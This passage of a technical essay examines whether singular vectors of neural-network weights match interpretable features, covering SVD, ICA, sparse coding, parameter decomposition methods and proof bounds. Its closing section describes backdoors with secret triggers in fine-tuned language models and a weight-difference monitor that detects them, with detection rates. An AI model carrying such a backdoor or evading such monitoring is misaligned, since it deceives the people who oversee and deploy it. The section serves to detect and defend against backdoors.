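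Exact alignment requires evenly spread features, but a second theorem allows some unevenness, as long as a measure of it stays below ½. Franco's group estimated this measure for GPT-2 small, using sparse autoencoder dictionaries in place of the true features. The values ranged from 10 to 55 depending on the layer, so the theorem doesn't apply to GPT-2 small.

Their simulations suggest that the theorem is too pessimistic. With unevenness close to GPT-2's maximum, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors was still above 0.75. That is encouraging, though a cosine of 0.75 is an angle of 41°. The simulated conditions were also favourable, because the features of interest started out perpendicular and the unevenness came from stretching the space in only one direction.

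The head also needs enough dimensions. When a head with 5 dimensions had to detect up to 10 pairs, the strongest pairs kept their own singular vectors, but the weakest all shared the last one. Franco's group gave every pair a different target strength, which avoids the nearly tied singular values discussed earlier. The features must also be common enough for the head to learn the pairs. Each feature was present in 52% of tokens by default, and alignment failed when this fell to 2% because the pairs then occurred too rarely. Many features of language are much rarer than 2%, though a language model also trains on far more text.

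### The same test in real models

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so Franco's group tested a consequence of alignment instead. An attention score is a sum with one term for each singular value σ, where r is the query token's activation, s is the key token's, and u and v are the singular vectors:

rᵀMs = σ₁(u₁·r)(v₁·s) + σ₂(u₂·r)(v₂·s) + …

If singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should make up most of the sum. Softmax depends on the differences between scores, so the analysis used the score for one token minus the average score for the others.

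They looked at attention heads in Pythia-160M, a small language model, that earlier work had linked to the indirect-object task. Late in training, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full difference in scores. Early in training, the sum was much less concentrated. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values unchanged, the concentration disappeared. A few terms were also enough in most of the GPT-2 heads they examined. The largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values, as one might expect from Ahmad's masks.

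The earlier work lacked this rotation control, which gives the best evidence that the singular vectors of attention heads are special directions. But we would also expect one to four terms if the singular vectors were mixtures of features. Suppose a head matches query feature a with key feature c, and b with d, where a and b are 60° apart, c and d are perpendicular, and all four have length one. The singular vectors on the query side are along a + b and a − b. If the query contains only a and the key only c, the attention score is 1, and the two terms contribute 0.75 and 0.25. The sum is highly concentrated even though neither singular vector is a feature. The test can show that a head uses a small subspace on a given input, but it doesn't identify which directions in that subspace are the features.

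Not every head was concentrated, perhaps because some respond to many features at once. Franco's group does not directly examine features in real models, leaving that to other work.

### Concepts in CLIP

CLIP maps images and text into a shared space, so its singular vectors can be compared with whole phrases instead of tokens. Gentile and colleagues used concepts from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, to describe the output singular vectors of attention heads in the last four of CLIP's 24 image layers. The simplest method lists the concepts nearest to each vector, like the word lists for GPT-2. These lists were coherent but captured only a narrow part of what the vector represents. Adding up the listed concepts reconstructed the vector poorly, and longer lists barely helped.

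A standard method for sparse reconstruction, which chooses each new concept to explain what the previous ones missed, produced much closer reconstructions, but its concepts often had little to do with one another. The lists for GPT-2 could therefore be readable and still leave out most of a vector, and a more complete description of the same vector may be harder to read.

Gentile's group therefore combined the two aims. Their method also builds up a weighted sum of concepts, but it favors concepts similar to those already chosen. It described one vector with "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", so that vector plausibly represents the number two. Other vectors were about shades of red, winter scenery and Californian beaches.

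A language model rated the coherence of these descriptions from 1 to 5, but the ratings are weak evidence about the vectors because the method selects for coherence. The reconstructions are a better check. When Gentile's group replaced the singular vectors of the last layer with their reconstructions, CLIP classified images almost as accurately as before. The group also searched a collection of 12 million images for those that best matched each vector, and a vision model judged that the images generally fitted the descriptions, especially in the last layer.

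The method could reveal some mixtures, such as a + b, which it would describe as a sum of dogs and cats, although its preference for similar concepts makes this look like a single theme. It cannot directly describe a − b because it allows only positive weights. If dogs and cats were the only available concepts, its best description would be "dogs", which has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with a − b. Some of the poorly reconstructed vectors might therefore be differences between features. Gentile's group suggests instead that they contain noise or other information without a clear meaning.

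Their most practical test used photographs of birds in front of the wrong kind of background, such as a waterbird on land. CLIP relies partly on the background and so makes mistakes. They removed the singular vectors whose descriptions mentioned backgrounds:

| Change to CLIP | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random singular vectors removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
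| Whole heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background singular vectors removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

If these vectors had mixed backgrounds with birds, removing them should have made the birds harder to recognise, so the improvement suggests that the two are largely separate. The test would not detect a vector that mixed forests with beaches, because both are backgrounds to be removed. Removing whole heads, which an earlier method had selected from activations, gave most of the same improvement, so the heads already provide much of the separation. Other edits had smaller effects. Strengthening the vectors relevant to a classification task raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1 percentage points, and removing vectors linked to unsafe content barely changed the results of unsafe text searches.

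### Contribution and energy

Two recent studies measure the effects of singular vectors rather than their meaning. In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak score each singular component of GPT-2's MLP matrices by its direct causal contribution to a prediction, and report that this finds the most important pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second network. A high score doesn't show that a component represents a single feature, because a component that mixed several features would score just as high if they all pushed the prediction the same way.

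In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) make a narrower comparison in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model. They split a weight matrix into blocks of columns, decomposed each block separately, and compared the resulting singular vectors with the same number from the whole matrix. Their score is the average share of the layer output's squared length that lies along each vector, minus the share along a random direction. In layer 12, the vectors from blocks of the MLP output matrix scored 0.122, and those from the whole matrix scored 0.015. For the attention output matrix, the scores were 0.202 and 0.090. They don't claim that either set of vectors has a meaning a person could recognise.

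The gap exists partly because the whole-matrix vectors are perpendicular to each other. The shares of energy along perpendicular vectors can't add up to more than 1. The default settings give 36 vectors for the MLP matrix, and the average share for 36 perpendicular vectors can't exceed 1/36 ≈ 0.028. The whole-matrix vectors averaged about half of that limit, so together they captured about half of the output's energy. Vectors from different blocks can overlap, so the same energy can count toward several of them. This is how their average could reach 0.122, which is above the limit for perpendicular vectors.

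## What is gained and lost by giving up orthogonality?

Orthogonality is useful because it selects one exact split of a matrix from infinitely many. Without it, we need another rule to choose a split. Every rule in use is based on a guess about what features are like, and most need data as well as weights.

### Simple entries

Psychologists faced this problem in factor analysis long before transformers existed. Factor analysis explains people's scores on many tests by a few hidden factors, and rotated factors fit the scores equally well. Louis Thurstone recommended rotating until each factor had a strong effect on a few tests and almost no effect on the rest, which he called simple structure. Henry Kaiser's 1958 varimax method squares each factor's effects on the tests, computes the variance of those squares for each factor, and chooses the rotation that makes the sum of the variances largest.

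For the matrix S = [25 20; 20 25], three exact splits score as follows.

| Columns | Squared entries | Varimax score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (4, 5) | 9, 0 and 16, 25 | 40.5 |
| Eigenvectors, scaled | 22.5, 22.5 and 2.5, 2.5 | 0 |
| √5(2, 1) and √5(1, 2) | 20, 5 and 5, 20 | 112.5 |

The eigenvectors get the lowest possible score, because each spreads its weight evenly over both coordinates. The third split gets the highest, and its directions are 37° apart. But if the network's features were (3, 0) and (4, 5), the directions varimax finds would be off by 27° and 12°. Varimax would be right only if the features had simple entries.

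That is plausible when each entry stands for a pixel or a token. In a hidden layer, it is plausible only if the individual coordinates are special, and the main reason to think they might be is the effect of Adam. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) applies a similar preference to language models with up to 27 billion parameters. It rewrites their matrices as units with few read and write connections. These units give a better tradeoff between circuit size and quality than learned sparse replacements do.

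Varimax also shows that we can't keep every guarantee. Rotating the scaled eigenvectors, as in the table, keeps the sum exact, but the directions are no longer perpendicular. Rotating the unit-length eigenvectors instead would keep them perpendicular, but cross terms would return to the output.

### Independent or sparse activity

Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses directions by how the activations vary. It whitens the data, then looks for the rotation that makes the components as statistically independent as possible. Whitened data are uncorrelated under every rotation, so correlations cannot identify this one. ICA instead uses the fact that a mixture of independent quantities is usually closer to a normal distribution than the quantities themselves.

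A feature that is zero on 90% of inputs and otherwise equally likely to be √10 or −√10 has a variance of 1 and an excess kurtosis of 7. If a second, independent feature has the same distribution, rotating the pair by an angle t multiplies the excess kurtosis by cos⁴t + sin⁴t, so it falls to 3.5 at 45°. ICA would therefore choose t = 0, where excess kurtosis is highest. If both features were normally distributed, excess kurtosis would be zero at every angle, so ICA could not use it to choose one. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that ICA can recover independent sources as long as at most one of them is normal.

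For an AND gate, ICA could improve on eigenvectors. If a and b occur independently, ICA returns a and b, and the interaction matrix in those coordinates has one number linking them, which a reader would immediately recognize as "a times b". But ICA doesn't remove cross terms, so a layer with 512 dimensions could still need all 131,328 numbers. Ordinary ICA also finds no more components than there are dimensions, and features of text are often far from independent. For example, a text that mentions a dog is more likely to mention a leash.

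Sparse coding drops both the limit on numbers and the assumption of independence. It looks for a dictionary of directions dᵢ that lets us write each input with few nonzero strengths aᵢ, by minimising

‖x − a₁d₁ − a₂d₂ − …‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

averaged over the data, with the directions held to a fixed length. A larger λ gives fewer active directions and a worse reconstruction.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field's 1996 paper on natural images is the classic contrast with principal components, which are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix. The principal components of small patches of photographs look like waves that cover the whole patch. Photographs have roughly the same statistics at every position, so the covariance between two pixels depends mostly on the displacement between them, and the eigenvectors of such a covariance matrix are waves. Olshausen and Field learned 192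 patterns from patches of 16 by 16 pixels, with a penalty for using many at once. Most of the patterns became short edges, each with its own position, angle and width, much like the stimuli that excite simple cells in the visual cortex. Principal components still capture the most variance for a given number of directions, but they don't look like the things that photographs contain.

If two unit features a and b are 60° apart, an input equal to a has a penalty of 1 when the dictionary contains a, but 0.87 + 0.5 = 1.37 when it instead contains the unit vectors along a + b and a − b. Sparse coding therefore favors the features. But if a and b always occur together in equal amounts, the penalty for the input a + b is 2 with the separate features and only 1.73 with the unit vector along their sum. Sparse coding then merges them, however different they might seem to a person.

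When feature directions are perpendicular, a dot product gives each feature's strength. With an overcomplete dictionary, we have to solve an optimisation problem for each input or train an encoder to approximate the answer, but the layer can represent more features. Shi and colleagues explain that a single linear map can recover every combination of active features only if the layer's width grows almost as the square of the number of active features. Sparse optimisation works with a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. They also warn that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common tests, so a good score doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found real features.

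### Letting several outputs decide

A bilinear layer has many outputs, and together they can settle what a single one leaves open, without any data. Suppose two outputs respond to the same two features with different strengths:

Q₁ = 3aaᵀ + bbᵀ
Q₂ = aaᵀ + 2bbᵀ

With a = (1, 0) and b = (½, √3/2), neither matrix has a or b as an eigenvector. The leading eigenvector of Q₁ is 10° from a, and that of Q₂ is 15° from b. But if we multiply Q₁ by the inverse of Q₂, we get

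Q₁Q₂⁻¹ = [3 −1.44; 0 0.5]

The eigenvectors of this matrix are (1, 0) and (1, 1.73), which are exactly the directions of a and b. Their eigenvalues, 3 and ½, are the ratios of each feature's strengths in the two outputs. To see why, put a and b side by side as the columns of A, so that Q₁ = AD₁Aᵀ and Q₂ = AD₂Aᵀ, where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices of strengths. Then

Q₁Q₂⁻¹ = AD₁Aᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹D₂⁻¹A⁻¹ = A(D₁D₂⁻¹)A⁻¹

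which is an eigendecomposition with the columns of A as eigenvectors. The product isn't symmetric, so its eigenvectors don't have to be perpendicular.

Earlier, we needed to know the features a and b before we could choose coordinates that made the eigenvectors match them. Here we don't, because the second output supplies an inner product under which a and b are orthogonal (aᵀQ₂⁻¹b = 0).

The ratios have to differ to determine the eigenvectors. If Q₂ were twice Q₁, the product would be half the identity, and every direction would be an eigenvector. If the ratios were nearly equal, small changes to the weights could shift the eigenvectors' directions a lot.

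A more serious problem is that two outputs give an answer even when there are no shared features to find. Whenever all the eigenvalues of Q₂ are positive, Q₁Q₂⁻¹ has a full set of real eigenvectors, whatever Q₁ is. A third output provides a test. If a and b are real features of the layer, Q₃ should also be a weighted sum of aaᵀ and bbᵀ, which an unrelated matrix would almost never be. (In trained layers, most interaction matrices have eigenvalues of both signs, and then the eigenvectors of the product may be complex.)

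### Kruskal's condition

Joseph Kruskal proved the general version in 1977. Suppose a third-order tensor is a sum of R terms, each built from three vectors:

bᵢⱼₖ = x₁ᵢy₁ⱼz₁ₖ + x₂ᵢy₂ⱼz₂ₖ + … (R terms)

For a set of vectors, let the k-rank be the largest number k such that every choice of k vectors from the set is linearly independent. If the k-ranks of the x's, the y's and the z's satisfy

k(x) + k(y) + k(z) ≥ 2R + 2

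then no other set of R terms gives the same tensor, apart from reordering the terms and rescaling the vectors within each one. No vectors need to be perpendicular. For a bilinear layer whose outputs are sums of squares, the x's and y's are both the feature directions, and each z lists one feature's strengths across the outputs. In the example above, z is (3, 1) for a and (1, 2) for b. All three k-ranks are 2, and 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 just meets the requirement.

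Kruskal's theorem can guarantee uniqueness with more features than dimensions, but not many more. With 512 dimensions and ten outputs, the left side is at most 512 + 512 + 10, so R can be at most 516. With 512 outputs, R can be at most 767. A decomposition with more terms may still be unique, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

It also fails if two features matter to only one output. Suppose a digit classifier uses the top stroke and bottom curve of a 5 only for the digit 5. The two features' lists of strengths are then multiples of each other, so k(z) = 1 and the left side can't exceed 2R + 1. The features really are ambiguous here, because we can rotate them into each other within the matrix for 5 without affecting any other output.

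AND gates cause the same failure. Writing a gate as a difference of squares takes two terms, and wherever the first has strength s, the second has strength −s. Their strengths are therefore proportional across all outputs, so the whole family of squares that we found for pq remains. Lieven De Lathauwer's block term decompositions (2008) allow pieces of higher rank, so they could treat the gate as one piece, which we could then factor to recover a and b.

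A unique decomposition can also be hard to interpret. A bilinear layer's hidden units already form a decomposition of this kind if we keep w and v separate instead of making the matrices symmetric. Each unit contributes w, v and its output weights as the three vectors. If there are few enough units, the theorem guarantees that they are the unique decomposition, and they may well be polysemantic.

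Computation is also harder. For matrices, the best approximation with k terms contains the best one with k − 1. Kolda and Bader point out that tensors lack this property. They add that a best approximation with a given number of terms may not exist, and that finding the smallest exact number of terms is NP-hard. Pearce and colleagues suggest sparse dictionary learning on the tensor, which would avoid the theorem's conditions by adding an assumption about sparsity.

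### Parts that most inputs don't need

Parameter decomposition favors parts that are needed on few inputs. Suppose a weight matrix only ever receives a or b, two vectors of equal length 60° apart, and maps them to perpendicular unit vectors y₁ and y₂, respectively. We can split the matrix into one part that sends a to y₁ and b to zero, and another that sends b to y₂ and a to zero. Singular value decomposition instead splits it along a + b and a − b. Both splits are exact, and all four parts have rank one. But on input a, the first split needs only one part, while the singular value decomposition needs both, because its parts output ½(y₁ + y₂) and ½(y₁ − y₂), which must be added to give y₁.

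Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), with a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Its components must add up to the network's weights (faithfulness), each input should need as few of them as possible (minimality), and each component should involve few matrices and have low rank (simplicity). For every input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, keeps the top k, and trains those to reproduce the network's output.

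*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists the drawbacks of APD. Each component has a value for every weight in the network, so 100 components take 100 times as much memory as the network. Someone has to choose k in advance, and even on toy models only a narrow range of settings recovers the known mechanisms. Gradients can also be poor estimates of how much each component matters.

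Their replacement, SPD, learns rank-one parts of individual matrices, so each part has one direction that it reads and one that it writes. It also learns to predict each part's causal importance g on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). During training, SPD multiplies every part by

g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A part with g = 1 always stays fully on, and a part with g = 0 may have any strength. A penalty on g then pushes as many parts as possible towards being removable.

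Without the random strengths, we could satisfy minimality by making a separate part for every training input. Each part would reproduce the right output for its input, and we would mark the others as unimportant. This would be a lookup table with no relation to how the network works. It fails under SPD because SPD turns the unimportant parts back on at random strengths, which ruins the output.

The number of parts can exceed the rank of the matrix, which makes room for superposition but also introduces errors. Take the triangle of rock, paper and scissors again, with a matrix that leaves every vector in its plane unchanged. One exact split is

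[1 0; 0 1] = ⅔(rock·rockᵀ + paper·paperᵀ + scissors·scissorsᵀ)

On the input "rock", the rock part produces two thirds of the output and the other two parts together produce the remaining third. Removing both of the other parts leaves an output that is too short but points the right way, and a later layer might still work with that. Removing just one of them tilts the output by 19°. So requiring the network to work after every combination of removals is stricter than requiring it to work after all the unimportant parts are removed at once.

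### From SPD to VPD

SPD already imposes that stricter requirement, but it checks only random strengths. The main change in VPD, the 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues, is an adversary that searches for the strengths of unimportant parts that damage the output most. They found that, without the adversary, some decompositions passed the random test even though removing certain combinations of parts made predictions worse than chance.

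The other main change is a penalty on parts that are needed often. Some rank-one parts served two unrelated functions, one for inputs with a positive dot product and one for inputs with a negative one, much as an eigenvector can merge two opposite patterns. Splitting such a part in two doesn't reduce the number of parts needed on any input, so minimality alone doesn't favor it. The new penalty grows roughly as n log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of tokens on which the part is needed. Splitting a part needed on 1,000 tokens into two parts needed on 500 each therefore lowers the penalty from about 9,970 to about 8,970.

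This lets VPD separate features that eigenvectors cannot. If a matrix contains y(a + b)ᵀ and a and b never occur together, VPD can split that term into yaᵀ and ybᵀ. No change of inner product could do that. But the weights contain no sign of the split, so the two parts describe how the network uses the direction a + b on its data, not something it stores separately.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 rank-one parts, of which 9,972 stayed in use, with about 205 needed per token. Each matrix has a rank of at most 768, so singular value decomposition would give at most 18,432 parts in total. VPD could have used more parts than that, but across the whole model it used only about half as many.

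Many of the parts were easy to describe. One key-matrix part in the second layer responds to the word "it", and one value-matrix part responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". A single pair of query and key parts handles much of the attention to recent tokens across several heads. Decomposing each head separately would have split this behaviour up.

The approximation is rough, though. The model's loss rises from 2.71 to only 2.72 with all the parts switched on, but to 2.94 with only the important ones, which is about the loss the original model had after 12% of its training.

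### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. With each method's usual training, VPD increased the loss less for the same number of active parts. Some of that advantage came from training VPD on the final output, and it disappeared when they trained the transcoders that way too. But the transcoders then worked well only on the kind of input they had trained with, which was either the original model's activations or activations that earlier transcoders had already altered. The table shows the increase in loss.

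| Method | Original activations | Altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors, while VPD's parts come from the network's own weights and are less able to do so. VPD also avoided feature splitting. When the group increased the number of available parts eightfold, VPD still used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, whereas transcoders used nearly all of theirs.

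The researchers measured readability by having a language model pick out the one text that didn't activate a given part. VPD's parts did about as well as ordinary transcoder features, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon and changed its write direction to favour the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects elsewhere. Fine-tuning a small add-on to the same matrix with 947 examples gave a better tradeoff than the hand edit on both of their measures of side effects. With ten examples, fine-tuning did better than the hand edit on nearby text but worse on text in general. They acknowledge that they picked a favourable case.

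### How robust is the decomposition?

If the supposedly unimportant parts really were unimportant, removing any combination of them would not change the output much. The damage depends on how long the adversary searches. The table gives the divergence between the original and altered models' predictions, where zero means the predictions are identical.

| Adversary's search steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
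| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts destroys the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness to such removals but don't think it should be complete, because in superposition inactive parts add small errors that mostly cancel, and an adversary could remove only those that push the output one way. The researchers have no firm answer on how much robustness is enough.

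The choice of strengths affects the explanation. For predicting the closing bracket in "< u , v >", 14 parts were sufficient when the group used each part's importance as its strength. With adversarial strengths, the same 14 parts failed completely, and a set that still worked was much larger. The shorter explanation is easier to read but leaves out much of what the model relies on.

### The price of learning the parts

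A standard routine computes eigenvectors and singular vectors, with nothing to tune. VPD has to be trained, which took 400,000 steps on about 13 billion tokens. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that predicts importances has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Applying VPD to a new model usually means adjusting six settings, including the weight on minimality and two learning rates, which need the most tuning.

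The result also varies from run to run. When the group decomposed the same model with different random seeds and matched each part to its most similar counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions, 0.52 for read directions, and only 0.28 for whole parts. Transcoders with their usual training scored 0.61 to 0.81, though those trained on the final output did no better than VPD. By contrast, a matrix with distinct singular values has the same singular vectors every time, apart from their signs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be many equally good decompositions. This is reasonable, but it would mean that the new rule doesn't single out one decomposition as orthogonality does.

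Optimisation can also produce mechanisms that the original network doesn't use. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. With so little data, SPD could build a new shortcut out of weights that GPT-2 didn't use for those sentences, and mark the real computation as removable. They reduced this problem by replacing only some of the layers at a time, which makes shortcuts unreliable. Removing one direction from the first MLP layer then lowered the probability of "golf" after Tiger Woods and left unrelated facts largely unaffected.

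It is also unclear whether VPD works on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that weights alone can't determine which parts are real. Their method, ASPD, ties each part to a feature of the activations and trains the parts to reproduce the output of the matrix they came from. They decomposed one matrix from each of three models. They then asked a language model to pick the intruder from five texts at a time, so guessing would score 0.20.

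| Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

VPD still performed poorly on the two larger models when small importances were ignored. Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves, on single matrices, so some of the gap may be due to tuning. Their own method gives up orthogonality and also doesn't require the parts to add up to the weights. They tested that requirement and left it out because it gave mixed or worse results. The parts only need to reproduce what the matrix does on the training data, so the method loses the exactness that made weight decompositions attractive.

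### Are the new parts more readable than singular vectors?

Nobody seems to have tested directly, in a language model, whether non-orthogonal components are easier to interpret than singular vectors. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* says that earlier methods such as singular value decomposition may be faithful but don't give minimal and simple components. That claim follows from how the methods work and doesn't show which components people can interpret. The main comparisons by Bushnaq's and Cao's groups don't include singular vectors.

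The closest comparison is Christensen and Smith's experiment on a two-layer attention model, which had to find an earlier copy of a token and output the token after it. SPD needed one part in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth. As a baseline, they repeatedly removed the smallest remaining singular value from whichever matrix was least affected. SPD matched the model's output with a smaller decomposition than the baseline, but the baseline had to keep the same pieces for every input, while SPD could use different ones for each. The baseline also relied on the assumption that the smallest singular values matter least, which Ahmad's masks contradict. The experiment measured the size of the decompositions but didn't test how readable they were.

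*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) compares the meanings of singular vectors with those of directions from a sparse autoencoder, but it decomposes a collection of steering vectors rather than weights. Steering vectors are directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Both methods gave coherent directions, but with different meanings. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the singular vectors gave one valid direction, for "online", and the autoencoder gave four, for "disruption", "grooming", "hacking" and "explosives".

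One could run the intruder test on both the singular vectors and the learned parts of the same weight matrix. The main difficulty would be deciding when a singular vector counts as active, because it responds at least slightly to almost every input and has no learned importance to separate the responses that matter from the rest.

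## What are orthogonal components good for when nobody can read them?

Some uses of a decomposition don't require anyone to interpret its parts. An attacker only needs directions that change the output, and someone writing a proof only needs a bound on the parts they leave out. These uses rely on the decomposition being exact, its parts being ranked, or there being no cross terms between them. These properties hold even if no part resembles a feature.

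### Adversarial masks

Pearce and colleagues added patterns called adversarial masks to images to fool their digit classifiers. They calculated the masks from the weights, without training anything or running the network.

The obvious mask is an eigenvector, but it can also raise the scores of other digits. If v is the top eigenvector for the digit 3, adding tv to an image x changes that eigenvector's contribution from λ(v·x)² to λ(v·x + t)². With a large enough t, this raises the score for 3. Suppose v₁ = (1, 0) belongs to 3 and v₂ = (0.8, 0.6) belongs to 8. Adding v₁ to an image also adds 0.8 to its component along v₂, so the score for 8 may rise too.

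We can avoid this with a mask m₁ that satisfies m₁·v₁ = 1 and m₁·v₂ = 0. In this example, m₁ = (1, −1.33). An image has far more pixels than there are eigenvectors to avoid, so many patterns satisfy the conditions, and the pseudoinverse gives the shortest one. If the eigenvectors are the rows of V, the masks are the columns of

V⁺ = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹

If the rows were perpendicular and had length one, VVᵀ would be the identity and each mask would equal its eigenvector. The more the eigenvectors overlap, the further the masks are from them. In the example, m₁ is 53° from v₁ and 1.67 times as long. This helps explain why the mask for a 3 doesn't look like a 3.

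Pearce and colleagues used the top ten positive eigenvectors and tested the masks for the first three. Although they had trained the classifier with noise, the masks did more damage than shuffled copies and caused more images to receive the intended wrong label. For a classifier trained without regularisation, they kept only the part of the mask on pixels at the outer edge of the image, and this also worked better than a shuffled mask. Those pixels are active in fewer than 1% of samples, so ordinary test images would hardly ever reveal this weakness.

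The eigenvectors affect the classifier's decisions, as predicted from the weights. But mixed features would pass this test just as well, as with the removal of singular vectors from GPT-2. Shuffling is also a weak control because it breaks up every stroke. Comparing the masks with ones made from the classifier's hidden units would show whether eigenvectors make especially effective masks.

### Limits on what we leave out

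Suppose we keep a few eigenvectors of an interaction matrix and discard the rest, whose eigenvalues lie between −0.05 and 0.1. For an input of length r, the discarded terms would have added between −0.05r² and 0.1r² to the output.

We can use this argument to prove facts about a classifier's decisions. The score for 5 minus the score for 3 is xᵀ(Q₅ − Q₃)x, and Q₅ − Q₃ has its own eigenvectors. Suppose the retained terms put 5 ahead by 0.5 on an input of length 2, and the discarded eigenvalues are in the range above. The discarded terms can then reduce the lead by at most 0.2, so 5 also beats 3 in the full network. For an input of length 4, they could reduce the lead by 0.8, so we can't tell which digit scores higher. Unlike the truncation tests on digits, which measured accuracy on a set of images, this argument also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

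Orthogonality gives us a smaller limit on the error from discarding weak components. If we discard 500 eigenvectors with eigenvalues of 0.01, the output for an input of length one changes by at most 0.01, because the input's squared components along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1. For 500 directions of the same strength that might overlap, we can guarantee only that the change is at most 5. We could get a better limit by adding the discarded parts into one matrix and finding its largest eigenvalue, but that uses eigenvectors again. So even someone who explains a layer with learned, overlapping parts may want an eigendecomposition of what those parts leave out.

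Pearce and colleagues suggest that one could bound a layer's output by measuring the weights that a circuit leaves out, but they don't work out an example.

### Proofs about a whole network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP, and had to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%, which can be proved by checking all 16.8 million possible inputs. Checking every input is impractical for larger models, so the group looked for proofs that needed less computation.

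The extended query-key matrix had one row and one column per number. Its largest singular value was about 7,800, and the next was about 13. The leading query-side vector was almost constant, and the key-side vector rose steadily with the number. The head therefore attends more to larger numbers, whatever number is at the query position. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

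This component is easy to read, but the proof also has to account for the others, which look like noise. The proof assumes that these other components do as much damage as possible. The table shows how much accuracy the group could prove with each method.

| Method of proof | Proven accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check the paths through the network separately | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
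| Approximate the query-key matrix, with a refined error bound | 67.5% | 2²² |
| The same, with error bounds from singular values alone | 28.4% | 2²² |
| Also approximate the path that bypasses the head, with singular values alone | 0.0003% | 2²² |

The second method uses about four million times less compute than the first, and its result is less than five percentage points worse. The last two rows show how weak a bound from singular values alone can be. A singular value limits the effect of the worst possible input direction, but the inputs to this matrix are individual numbers, which may never come close to that direction. The refined bound instead limits the largest difference between two entries in the same row, which is what matters for softmax.

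Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for models whose query-key matrix was closer to rank one. But when they separately approximated the matrices that make up the query-key matrix, the errors grew quickly. Each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound trivial. In a deep network, this could happen in many more places. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

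Understanding therefore helped with the proofs, and most of those that took little compute would have been useless without it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound or a proof that takes less compute. The method also requires an exact definition of good performance, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers but not for a chatbot.

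### Monitoring what fine-tuning changed

We can also use orthogonal components to check models that someone else has fine-tuned. The main worry is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Testing rarely finds one because the tester doesn't know the trigger. But if the original model is public, we can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned ones and decompose the difference, ΔW.

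The way training changes weights gives us reason to expect a backdoor among the leading singular vectors. Each training example changes a weight matrix by a sum of rank-one pieces, each combining an input activation with the change in output that would reduce the error. If many examples share a trigger and a response, their pieces point in similar directions and add up to a large component.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) introduces WeightWatch, a monitor that uses the singular vectors of ΔW without anyone having to interpret them. For every layer, it takes the top 20 output singular vectors of ΔW from the attention-output matrix and the top 20 from the MLP's output matrix. It measures the cosine similarity between these vectors and the model's activations on ordinary traffic, then flags any later input whose similarities fall outside the range seen so far.

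The rate of false alarms has a simple limit. If n inputs come from the same source, the last one has a 1/n chance of giving the highest value along a direction and a 1/n chance of giving the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations, that is about 5%. The actual rates were much lower:

| What fine-tuning added or removed | Flagged | False alarms |
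|---|---|---|
| Backdoors in low-rank adapters, four types | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoor in a low-rank adapter, multiple triggers | 67% | 0.2% |
| Backdoors, all weights trained | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors from poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Knowledge of Harry Potter removed | 91% | 1.8% |
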